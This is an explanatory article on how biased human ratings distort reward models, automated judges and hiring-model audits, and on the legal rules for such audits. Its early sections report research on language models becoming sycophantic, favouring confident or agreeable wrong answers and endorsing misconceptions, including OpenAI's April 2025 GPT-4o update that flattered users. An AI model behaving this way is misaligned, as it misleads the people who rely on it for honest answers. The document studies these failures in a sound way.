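In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5. A separate group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

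The researchers then instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked some of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers, and thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers were not neutral, since they expected this result, but they had checked the facts carefully.

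Crowdworkers also showed something like the halo effect in supervisors' ratings. When an answer belonged to a different question, they marked it down for factual errors as well as irrelevance, even though their instructions were to judge the facts regardless of the question.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, which means seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways, for instance by endorsing a mistake. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection of crowdworkers' choices, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single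 feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each answer agreed with it. They did this for three collections of human choices:

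| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In the remaining comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and in HH-RLHF it is stronger for valid factual claims (+14.5) than for invalid moral ones. This is evidence against the idea that people reward flattery regardless of the facts. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers to their own questions. Community Alignment, designed to study diverse values, used annotators from five countries. As with the ten-point and six-point teaching evaluations, how judgments are collected may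 affect the bias, but these datasets also contain different questions.

Length is harder to classify. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said which qualities they valued in AI answers and then scored 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were at least as closely related to the scores as text-based measures of the qualities it had. Some of those measures may have been poor. People who valued a quality did give higher scores to models that other participants perceived as having it.

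Longer answers are sometimes better. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports that an answer one standard deviation longer than the alternative is preferred about 60% of the time, rising to 66% for some kinds of prompt. A developer who removed all effect of length from the rewards would also stop rewarding some of what people reasonably want.

### From raters' choices to reward models

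Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models respond to surface features more strongly than people do. They rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. Across the reward models and automated judges, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, but about 15% of the time on lists, because people liked lists too.

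The researchers then looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, models chose the answer with the list 89.5% of the time.

That increase can occur even if the reward model fits its data accurately. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.64 points. If two answers differ only in that one has a list, the one with the list always scores 0.64 points higher. Picking the higher score therefore selects the list 100% of the time, because the score doesn't vary from person to person and moment to moment as human choices do.

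More recent reward models have some of the same faults and a few new ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. When a correct answer began with an expression of uncertainty, the models' accuracy in picking it over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could answer correctly by itself, the model favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

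On school mathematics problems, an older reward model favoured long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised correct answers for being long. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hesitancy biases by finding the direction that corresponded to each bias in a model's internal numbers and subtracting it. Accuracy on a broad benchmark barely changed, with the length correction lowering it from 70.1% to about 69%. The technique failed to correct the bias towards agreeing with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also harmed something useful, such as agreement with right ones.

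### Training searches for high scores

The customer support firm's model scores job applicants' files without changing them, so a mistaken preference for some detail affects only the applicants whose files contain it. A language model in training writes new answers, and the training software keeps adjusting the model to increase the reward. If a confident tone raises the reward, the model can learn to use that tone in every answer.

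In the refund example, supervisors would choose the confident wrong answer over the hesitant correct one about 55% of the time. A language model trained only to maximise the reward would learn to give the wrong answer almost always, so even slight contamination of the labels can determine the model's behaviour.

A milder kind of search, called best-of-N sampling, has the same tendency. The language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Suppose all the chatbot's answers to a question are equally correct and half are confident. With four answers to choose from, the chance that at least one is confident is

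1 − 0.5⁴ = 94%

so the chatbot gives a confident answer 94% of the time, compared with the supervisors' 60% preference. If the answers also differed in correctness, tone would decide fewer of the selections.

Real results are more mixed than this arithmetic. Sharma and colleagues tested both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning with the reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant. Best-of-N sampling reduced two forms of sycophancy, probably because the reward model also rewarded truthfulness. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only source of sycophancy.

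In another test, the researchers wrote persuasive answers endorsing 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored these above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the corrections included no explanation and the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model. When the corrections included an explanation, the persuasive answers usually scored lower, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45% of the time.

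Removing one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier findings that training greatly amplifies human raters' slight preference for longer answers. It identifies sycophancy and expressed confidence as the features most likely to change when developers suppress length. If longer answers no longer score higher, training will reinforce other features that still raise the score.

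### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

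This is good evidence that OpenAI considered the ratings part of the problem, but weaker evidence of how much they contributed. OpenAI called its view an early assessment and said that other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, may also have played a part. It didn't publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs ratings.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. These users seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

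The user trial, like the firm's test on held-out ratings, measured whether people would approve of the new answers, the same kind of judgment that had helped to train the model. A thumbs-up records that someone was pleased at that moment, which may be because the answer was useful or because it said they were right. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was some of the little evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

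### Automated judges in place of raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often ask a language model, called an automated judge, to choose between answers instead. They use its choices to compare products and sometimes as rewards in training.

An automated judge can add biases that the raters it replaces don't have. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, three commercial language models chose the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

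Instructions to the judge can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". This guide built a bias against such corrections into the label, whereas the rubric for the admissions models kept irrelevant information out.

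They trained a small language model on each of 20 such guides, and another on a guide favouring the opposite value. The gap in unwarranted agreement between the two sets of models grew as training went on:

| Training steps | Gap in unwarranted agreement, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

Here the search enlarged a bias in the scores, but only modestly, even after 1,000 steps. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause problems. With 20 random values, the gaps went in both directions.

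Developers usually check an automated judge by comparing its choices with people's. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, did this for several judges and then tried to correct them. Their method starts with a small set of choices that people have confirmed. It represents each choice by the difference between the embeddings of the winning and losing answers. It then reverses any of the judge's other choices that look unlike the confirmed ones.

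The small model Mistral's choices matched people's 38–59% of the time before the correction and 63–68% afterwards, depending on the type of question. Qwen's agreement rose from 56–69% to 63–71%, though it fell slightly on two types of question. The method also recovered much of the agreement that judges lost when the researchers padded answers, changed their emotional tone or inserted distractions.

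The largest gain was on one set of questions, where Mistral's agreement rose from 37.6% to 63.5%. This is only slightly better than reversing every one of Mistral's original choices, which would have raised agreement to about 62.4% because the researchers excluded ties.

A more basic limit is that the method treats human choices as correct. If people favour confident answers, the answers they confirm as better will tend to be confident, and the correction may push the judge towards favouring confidence too. The researchers' mathematical guarantee assumes that biases such as a preference for long answers are nearly unrelated to the direction of human-approved improvement. Hosking's and Sharma's results give reasons to doubt this. The embeddings also came from a Skywork reward model, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found the tilt towards lists in Skywork's training data.

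Agreement with people can even rank judges in the wrong order. Suppose the firm's supervisors choose the better of two answers 80% of the time. One automated judge is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Another judge copies the supervisors exactly, including their mistakes, so it agrees with them 100% of the time but is right only 80% of the time. A firm that chose judges by how often they agreed with the supervisors would choose the worse one. To discover this, the firm would need some questions whose answers it had checked by other means, such as looking up the refund rule.

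### When raters can disagree and both be right

So far the examples have assumed that one answer is better and that anyone who chooses the other is mistaken. Many researchers who study annotation reject this for subjective questions, such as whether a remark is offensive. Chew and colleagues extend their measurement model to allow for it:

the right label in one annotator's view = shared interpretation + that annotator's stable difference in interpretation

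Averaging many annotators' labels would erase these real differences in view along with the random slips.

Researchers tried to separate labeling errors from legitimate disagreement using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators judged everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. When labels were compared with the consensus, the odds of error were about nine times higher for ambiguous pairs than for clear ones. But annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels on ambiguous pairs than on clear ones. They seem to have had coherent reasons for readings that others didn't share.

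Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths fit this task better than a single shared one, but their evidence is suggestive at best. They identified ambiguous pairs partly from the annotators' disagreements, so the ninefold figure is somewhat circular. Judges' strictness accounted for the most variation in who accepted whose labels (1.16), followed by the difficulty of the pair (0.94). Whether particular annotators tended to accept each other's readings accounted for much less (0.23). Differences in strictness look more like differences in leniency between supervisors than different views of the truth. All these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

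Differences in taste cause problems for a reward model even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's users want detailed answers and 40% want brief ones. The reward model gives detail 0.41 points, the same as it gave a confident tone, and training produces detailed answers for everyone. The recorded choices may not distinguish this majority taste from the bias toward a confident tone.

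The obvious remedy is to learn what each person wants, but in a study by Chen and colleagues, information about the individual improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of everyone together. People had stable differences in how much they rewarded length, but most had held only about six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. Personalisation can also increase unwarranted agreement, which rose by an average of 7 points across 14 language models when Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a short profile of the user before a question.

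Some choices are sounder than others, even though people differ. According to Chew and colleagues, Wallach and co-authors argued in 2025 that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, so evaluators must define what they want to measure and then show that their tests measure it. A supervisor who prefers a chatbot reply that confidently misstates the firm's refund rule has made an error, but more than one level of detail may be good. A single choice between two replies combines judgments about accuracy and detail, so the firm would need to ask about each separately.

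## Audits that compare a model only with its own labels

The customer support firm will probably audit its model before using it to rank applicants. The usual audits compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, and the firm's only recorded outcomes are its supervisors' ratings.

Suppose the firm has equal numbers of older and younger employees, who perform equally well. In both groups, performance follows a bell curve with an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and for simplicity ratings can go above 5. Supervisors rate younger employees accurately and older ones exactly 0.4 points too low. The firm's model reproduces every rating exactly, and the firm selects anyone who scores 4 or more. Now imagine a second model that predicts everyone's true performance exactly. An auditor who has only the ratings would get these results:

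| Audit | Model that copies the ratings | Model that predicts true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0 | 0.08 |
| People rated 4 or more whom the model rejects | 0% in both groups | 0% in both groups |
| People rated below 4 whom the model selects | 0% in both groups | 0% of younger, 15% of older |
| Average rating of people who score 4.0 | 4.0 in both groups | 4.0 for younger, 3.6 for older |
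| Impact ratio | .60 | 1.00 |

Each audit that uses the ratings either favours the model that copies them or doesn't distinguish between the two models. The impact ratio favours the better model, but only because it doesn't use the ratings.

### Accuracy and error rates

The first row of the table shows held-out accuracy. Auditors often also split errors by group and type. The false negative rate is the share of people labelled "good" whom the model rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of people labelled "not good" whom it selects. If a rating of 4 or more counts as good, the copying model makes no errors of either type against these labels. But it rejects 40% of the older employees whose true performance deserves a 4 or more, and none of the younger ones.

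Biased labels can also make audits conflict with one another. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that if the share of people labelled "good" differs between two groups, no imperfect model can be calibrated for both groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. In the example, 31% of younger employees and 18% of older ones are rated at least 4. That difference comes entirely from the supervisors, but it might lead the firm to spend months deciding whether to give up calibration or equal error rates.

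### Calibration by group

A model is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. The copying model passes at every score, because each person's rating equals their score. But the average true performance of people with score s is

younger: s

older: s + 0.4

An older employee who scores 3.6 performs as well as a younger one who scores 4.0, but only the younger one is selected. The model would pass the audit just as easily if the markdown for older employees were two points. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was also roughly calibrated to its own label, cost, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

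Hickman and colleagues mention another unsuitable outcome, release on bail, which some studies of criminal defendants used in place of reoffending. Poor defendants may stay in jail because they can't afford bail, so a model calibrated to that outcome would partly predict wealth.

A model can also fail a calibration check because it leaves out a bias in the ratings. Suppose the firm's application files contain nothing that indicates age. The model then gives older and younger people with the same file the same score, which is 0.2 points below their expected performance. On average, younger people's ratings are 0.2 points above their scores, and older people's are 0.2 below. An auditor would conclude that the model overrates older people. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group would correct this apparent error by raising younger people's scores by 0.2 and lowering older people's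 by 0.2, which would restore the full 0.4-point markdown of older people.

### Cleary's test

Personnel psychologists have a similar audit, which Liu and colleagues used at Amazon. It is named after T. Anne Cleary, who in 1968 examined whether an admissions test predicted college grades equally well for Black and white students. By Cleary's definition, a test is biased against a group if its members consistently do better than their scores predict. Psychologists usually check this with a regression:

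rating = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group) + error

In the firm's case, group is 1 for older employees and 0 for younger ones. If d is zero, c is the gap in ratings between older and younger employees with the same score. Otherwise, that gap changes with the score. A model passes if neither c nor d clearly differs from zero, meaning one line fits both groups.

The copying model passes, with b equal to 1 and everything else equal to 0. If the firm could put true performance on the left side instead of the rating, c would be 0.4. In Hickman and colleagues' terms, the model has measurement bias because its scores are systematically too low for one group, but an audit against the ratings shows no predictive bias.

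The test was more informative in its original setting, because the people who wrote the admissions test didn't assign the college grades. A model trained on ratings isn't independent of them in this way. If the firm fits an ordinary least squares regression with age group as an input, c is exactly zero on the training records, however biased the ratings are, and it will probably be close to zero on new ratings from the same supervisors. The Amazon test was somewhat stronger, since the training labels and the audit ratings came from different people, although both groups could share a prejudice.

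### Why the impact ratio fails in both directions

The impact ratio uses only the share of each group that the model selects, so it can be calculated without labels. The copying model selects 30.9% of younger people and 18.4% of older ones, for a ratio of 0.60. This is well below 0.8, so an auditor would investigate.

But an auditor can't tell from the ratio whether the gap reflects biased ratings or a real difference in performance. If older employees really performed 0.4 points worse and supervisors rated everyone accurately, a model that copied the ratings would get the same audit results as it would if the ratings were biased. Its scores would then be correct for everyone, and raising older employees' scores to close the gap would make the model less accurate.

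The ratio also depends on the firm's cutoff. If the firm selected everyone who scored at least 2.5, the same markdown would give a ratio of .86, and the model would pass.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. To decide whether a gap was statistically significant, Bommasani and colleagues used the standard test for two proportions:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If the firm selects 30 of 100 younger applicants and 18 of 100 older ones, z is 1.99. If it selects 15 of 50 and 9 of 50, the ratio is still .60 but z is 1.40. A small employer could therefore have the same gap as a large one without reaching the threshold.

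A good selection ratio doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. Suppose half of the older employees have asked for flexible hours. Supervisors mark them down by 0.8 points and rate the other half accurately, so the average markdown for older employees is still 0.4. The firm notices the gap and adds 0.4 to every older person's score. It now selects about 32% of older people and 31% of younger ones, for a ratio of .96, but the older people who asked for flexible hours are still scored 0.4 points too low and the other older people are scored 0.4 too high.

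Among older people, however, it selects 46% of those who haven't asked for flexible hours and 18% of those who have. Someone whose work merits a 4.3 but who asked for flexible hours gets a 3.9 and is rejected, while someone whose work merits a 3.7 gets a 4.1 and is selected. The correction has equalised the groups, but the ranking still reflects the supervisors' dislike of flexible hours. US law forbids adjusting test scores like this by race or sex, but a developer who searches for a model with an acceptable ratio, as pymetrics did, can have the same problem.

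### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers in the city that use an automated tool to help choose people for jobs or promotions to have an independent audit from the past year and publish a summary. The auditor must calculate impact ratios, which compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. For the copying model, these shares would be 58% and 42%, a ratio of .73.

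The firm wouldn't have to calculate that ratio, because the law doesn't cover age. The law also sets no passing mark and doesn't require the auditor to examine the training labels or check whether the scores predict performance.

The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in the country. Sarah Bana, one of Bommasani's co-authors, warns employers against relying on a vendor's clean audit. She thinks the legal exposure lies with the hiring firm, as quoted in Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026). Vendors may face claims too, and Dunham describes a pending lawsuit against the software company Workday in which the plaintiffs allege discrimination by age and disability as well as race. The judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer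 under federal discrimination law.

### The Uniform Guidelines

The US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, address the labels much more directly. They tell employers to consider possible bias both in choosing a measure of job performance and in applying it. Because subjective evaluations may be biased, employers should develop rating methods and instructions to raters carefully. They should also check every performance measure for anything that would unfairly change a group's scores, especially if groups' scores differ significantly. And they should keep selection scores from influencing ratings. This contamination could occur if the firm's supervisors saw aptitude scores.

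The Guidelines, as quoted in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), also require an employer that validates a test against ratings to document how it "observed, recorded, evaluated, and quantified" them. An auditor would therefore have a reason to ask for the rating form and the supervisors' instructions.

However, the Guidelines don't require a validity study if a selection procedure has no adverse impact, which federal agencies usually judge by the impact ratio. A developer who adjusts a model until the ratio reaches 0.8 may therefore never have to examine the ratings. In the flexible-hours example, the firm's correction would remove the legal requirement for the investigation most likely to uncover the problem. The Guidelines don't cover age discrimination either, although a separate federal law does.

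Their future is also in doubt. In the opinion, dated 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the Justice Department, concluded that the validation rules are unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected to their 34 "essential" documentation requirements for studies that compare test scores with job performance, and argued that such burdens push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination.

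The concern about incentives seems reasonable, since choosing a model for its impact ratio can be much easier than validating it. But the Office's remedy would give employers even less reason to examine their labels. It would presume that selection procedures are job-related and require an employer to show only that a procedure rationally serves a valid business purpose, a standard that a model predicting supervisors' ratings would easily meet.

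The opinion is not itself law, so employers can still face claims over unequal outcomes, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Since then, the agencies have moved at different speeds:

- On 24 June, the White House's regulatory office approved the continued collection of applicants' race, ethnicity and sex under the Guidelines until 30 June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026).
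- The federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring rules but kept the requirement that selection procedures be related to the job. The change took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, which expects little practical effect on private employers.
- The Labor Department's contracting office listed its version of the Guidelines among the regulations covered by OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, which took effect on 26 October.
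- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department sent rules rescinding the Guidelines to the White House for review on 16 October. Both were still pending on 4 December, according to the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*.

The EEOC had planned to finish in November, with the change taking effect in January 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that the change covers only the interpretive part of the Guidelines, and that the EEOC put the record-keeping rules on a slower schedule. The firm also thinks courts may keep using the validation principles after the Guidelines are gone, because those principles reflect decades of validation research and Supreme Court decisions. The underlying civil rights statute, Title VII, would not change.

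Under Title VII, if a challenger shows that a selection procedure causes unequal outcomes and the employer proves that the procedure is job-related, the challenger must then show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less unequal outcomes. If a court measured effectiveness by supervisors' ratings, the model that predicts true performance would seem less effective than the one that copies the ratings, because its average squared error against those ratings is 0.08 instead of 0. The Office of Legal Counsel would make such a challenge harder still by deferring to the employer whenever an alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

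### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the labels most directly. It classes software for recruitment, promotion and evaluating workers as high-risk, and Article 10 sets rules for the data used to develop such systems. Developers must keep track of how they collected and labelled the data, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. They must also look for and take steps to reduce biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, including age discrimination.

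To state its assumptions, the firm would have to write down that it treats a supervisor's rating as a measure of job performance. But Article 10 doesn't specify what evidence would show that this assumption holds, and comparing groups' average ratings wouldn't show whether it does.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for hiring systems. Whether they bind an employer in December 2026 depends on the outcome of that proposal.

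### Professional testing standards

Psychologists who build selection tests also follow two sets of professional guidance, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) and SIOP's *Principles* (2018). Neither is law, though expert witnesses often rely on them in court. According to Hickman and colleagues, both reject equal outcomes as a definition of fairness, because groups of applicants may really differ in their qualifications. Unequal outcomes should prompt a closer look for bias. This avoids treating every gap as a fault, but it doesn't prompt an employer to examine a model with an impact ratio of .96.

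Both documents treat contamination and deficiency as sources of bias, and these concerns apply to a supervisor's rating as much as to a test. The *Principles* also require confidence in the criterion before anyone tests for predictive bias. By that standard, the firm shouldn't report that its model passed Cleary's test until it has some reason to trust the ratings. The *Principles* leave it to professional judgment how much evidence is enough.

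## Audits that bring in outside evidence

Suppose the ratings of younger employees at the customer support firm average 0.4 points more than those of older employees. If b is the part of the gap that comes from supervisors marking older employees down, the rest is a real difference:

true gap in performance = 0.4 − b

The firm's ratings fit any value of b, from 0 (no bias) to 0.4 (nothing but bias) or higher, and more ratings from the same supervisors wouldn't narrow that range. Statisticians call this an identification problem. To solve it, the firm needs a fact or an assumption that doesn't come from the ratings.

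### Calibration against a second measure

The hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues could show which way the cost label was wrong because the hospital also had test results. The firm could create something similar by having a random sample of employees handle the same set of test calls. Scorers who don't know who took each call mark it from 1 to 5. The firm then subtracts each person's test score from their rating and compares the averages:

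estimated markdown = average (rating − test score) of younger employees − average (rating − test score) of older employees

If younger employees average 3.7 in ratings and 3.5 on the test, and older employees average 3.3 and 3.5, the estimated rating bias is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4 points. The estimate doesn't change if the test scorers are stricter than the supervisors by the same amount for everyone. But if the scorers spread their marks more widely, a real difference between the groups will look larger on the test than in the ratings, and the estimate will be wrong.

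Comparing older and younger employees who have the same rating is misleading because ratings contain random error. With a reliability of .60, the best estimate of someone's performance lies 40% of the way from their rating back to their group's average. Suppose older employees' true performance averages 0.4 points lower and supervisors are fair. Older employees will then score about 0.16 points lower on the test than younger ones with the same rating, and an auditor might conclude that supervisors favour older employees.

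The test scores can also check the model. The auditor repeats Cleary's regression with the test score in place of the rating:

test score = a + b × prediction + c × group + error

In the earlier example where files partly revealed age, older people did 0.24 points better than younger people with the same prediction, so c would be about 0.24. With ratings on the left side of the equation, c would be close to zero. A nonzero c means the predictions are wrong for one group on average, though either biased labels or missing inputs could cause this.

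This assumes that the test's errors are the same for both groups. If the scorers can hear employees' voices and mark older employees down by 0.2 points, the audit will find only half of a 0.4-point markdown in supervisors' ratings. The test could also be deficient because it leaves out part of the job. If younger employees do more to coach new starters, and supervisors rightly give them credit for it, that credit will look like bias in the audit.

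### Blind re-rating

The firm can also have other people score work it already has. It gives them transcripts of ordinary calls with the employee's name, age and branch removed, then compares their scores with the supervisors' ratings, as it did with the test scores. If these blind readers find no gap between older and younger employees where the supervisors found one of 0.4 points, either the supervisors marked older employees down unfairly or they saw something that isn't in the transcripts.

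The firm could also randomly assign an identity to each transcript, as researchers did in the experiments with swapped names. This would test whether today's supervisors rate identical work differently depending on the employee's age, which a comparison with blind readers can't isolate. But supervisors may judge strangers differently from their own staff, so the result wouldn't show the size of the error in the stored ratings.

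Readers should not see the original rating either. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, Farahat (2026) audited a language model that had labelled LinkedIn job postings as remote or not for a study of remote workers' pay. When a person checked postings with the salary visible, the relationship between pay and their decisions about which jobs were remote was about three times as steep as when the salary was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive, not conclusive, but hiding the rating takes the firm almost no effort.

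Hiding too much can also remove useful evidence. Removing every sentence that mentioned pay would have deleted the evidence of remote work from 6–12% of the postings, so Farahat removed only the amounts. Two readers, one of them a language model, coded each posting separately and quoted the phrase they based their decision on. Disagreements were settled by a written rule. When a posting didn't mention where the work took place, the readers marked it as undetermined, and Farahat calculated the results under two assumptions about such postings.

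Blind readers still miss unfairness in how the firm assigns work. If it sends the angriest customers to older employees, readers may give those employees low marks for bad calls without knowing why they had so many. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, but recordings would reveal the speaker's approximate age.

### Signal detection where the truth is known

For yes-or-no labels, an auditor can estimate how much evidence a labeller needs before saying "yes". Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fairness On The Ground* how their team at Facebook adapted signal detection theory, a model from psychology, to do this. In their hypothetical example, reviewers decide whether posts break a rule against bullying, and an expert's decisions on a sample of posts serve as the correct answers.

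The model assumes that each case gives the labeller an impression of a certain strength. Impressions of true "no" cases follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of true "yes" cases follow an equally wide curve centred on d′. The labeller says "yes" when the impression exceeds a threshold t. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the two error rates give both numbers:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − false positive rate)

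d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(false negative rate)

A third formula gives the implied threshold, the chance that a case right at the labeller's cutoff is truly a "yes". Here φ is the share of true "yes" cases in the group:

implied threshold = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ) / φ) × exp(−t × d′ + d′² / 2))

Suppose an expert panel decides which of the firm's employees are good, half of each age group are, and supervisors make these errors:

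| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Others labelled "good" | 16% | 8% |
| Good employees labelled "not good" | 16% | 27% |
| d′ | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| t | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Implied threshold | 50% | 69% |

The supervisors distinguish good employees from others equally well in both age groups, but they need to be 69% sure before calling an older employee good and only 50% sure for a younger one.

Comparing error rates alone can miss this difference. If only 30% of older employees were good and supervisors made each type of error 16% of the time in both groups, the implied threshold for older employees would be 30%, so supervisors would be calling them good on weaker evidence. Bakalar and colleagues also point out that easy cases affect error rates. A group that posts many messages like "Happy birthday!" will have a low false positive rate, however harshly reviewers treat its doubtful posts.

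The two curves don't fit the cases if posts are clearly bullying, clearly harmless or truly ambiguous, with little in between. The method also measures only one kind of prejudice. A supervisor who rushes through older employees' reviews will make more errors in both directions, which lowers d′, but d′ will also be low if the older employees' work is harder to judge. And if the expert panel shares the supervisors' prejudice, the analysis won't reveal it.

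### Rater models and measurement invariance

Where no expert truth exists, statisticians often try to infer it from several raters' scores. Chew and colleagues describe two such models. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. GLAD, from 2009, also estimates how difficult each item is. For the firm, a similar model might be

rating = employee's performance + supervisor's leniency + supervisor's adjustment for the employee's age group + noise

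If several supervisors rate the same people, this model can find a supervisor who is unusually hard on older employees. It can't find the average adjustment. Subtracting 0.4 from every supervisor's adjustment for older employees, and adding 0.4 to all those employees' performance, would leave every predicted rating unchanged. Suppose three supervisors rate the same staff:

| Supervisor | Gap in ratings between younger and older | Markdown if the groups perform equally | Markdown if younger employees are 0.4 points better |
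|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Z | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Z is 0.8 points harder on older employees than X, but this gap could mean that Z is prejudiced and X is fair, or that X is inflating older employees' ratings. If all three raters share a bias, their ratings alone can't distinguish it from a real difference in performance.

Measurement invariance analysis makes a similar comparison between the items on a form. It checks whether people from different groups with the same overall performance get the same average score on each item. If older employees score 0.3 points lower on accuracy and on speed but 0.9 lower on "energy", the gap on "energy" is 0.6 points larger than on the other items. The method relies on some of the items being fair. Because of the halo effect, supervisors with a generally low opinion of older employees are likely to mark them down on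 every item, and the form would then pass the analysis.

### Assigning people to evaluators at random

In ordinary records, supervisor Z's older staff may be weaker than X's. If the firm assigned new starters to supervisors at random, their groups would be alike on average, and any difference between Z's gap and X's beyond chance would have to come from the supervisors. It could come from how they train and manage people as well as how they rate them.

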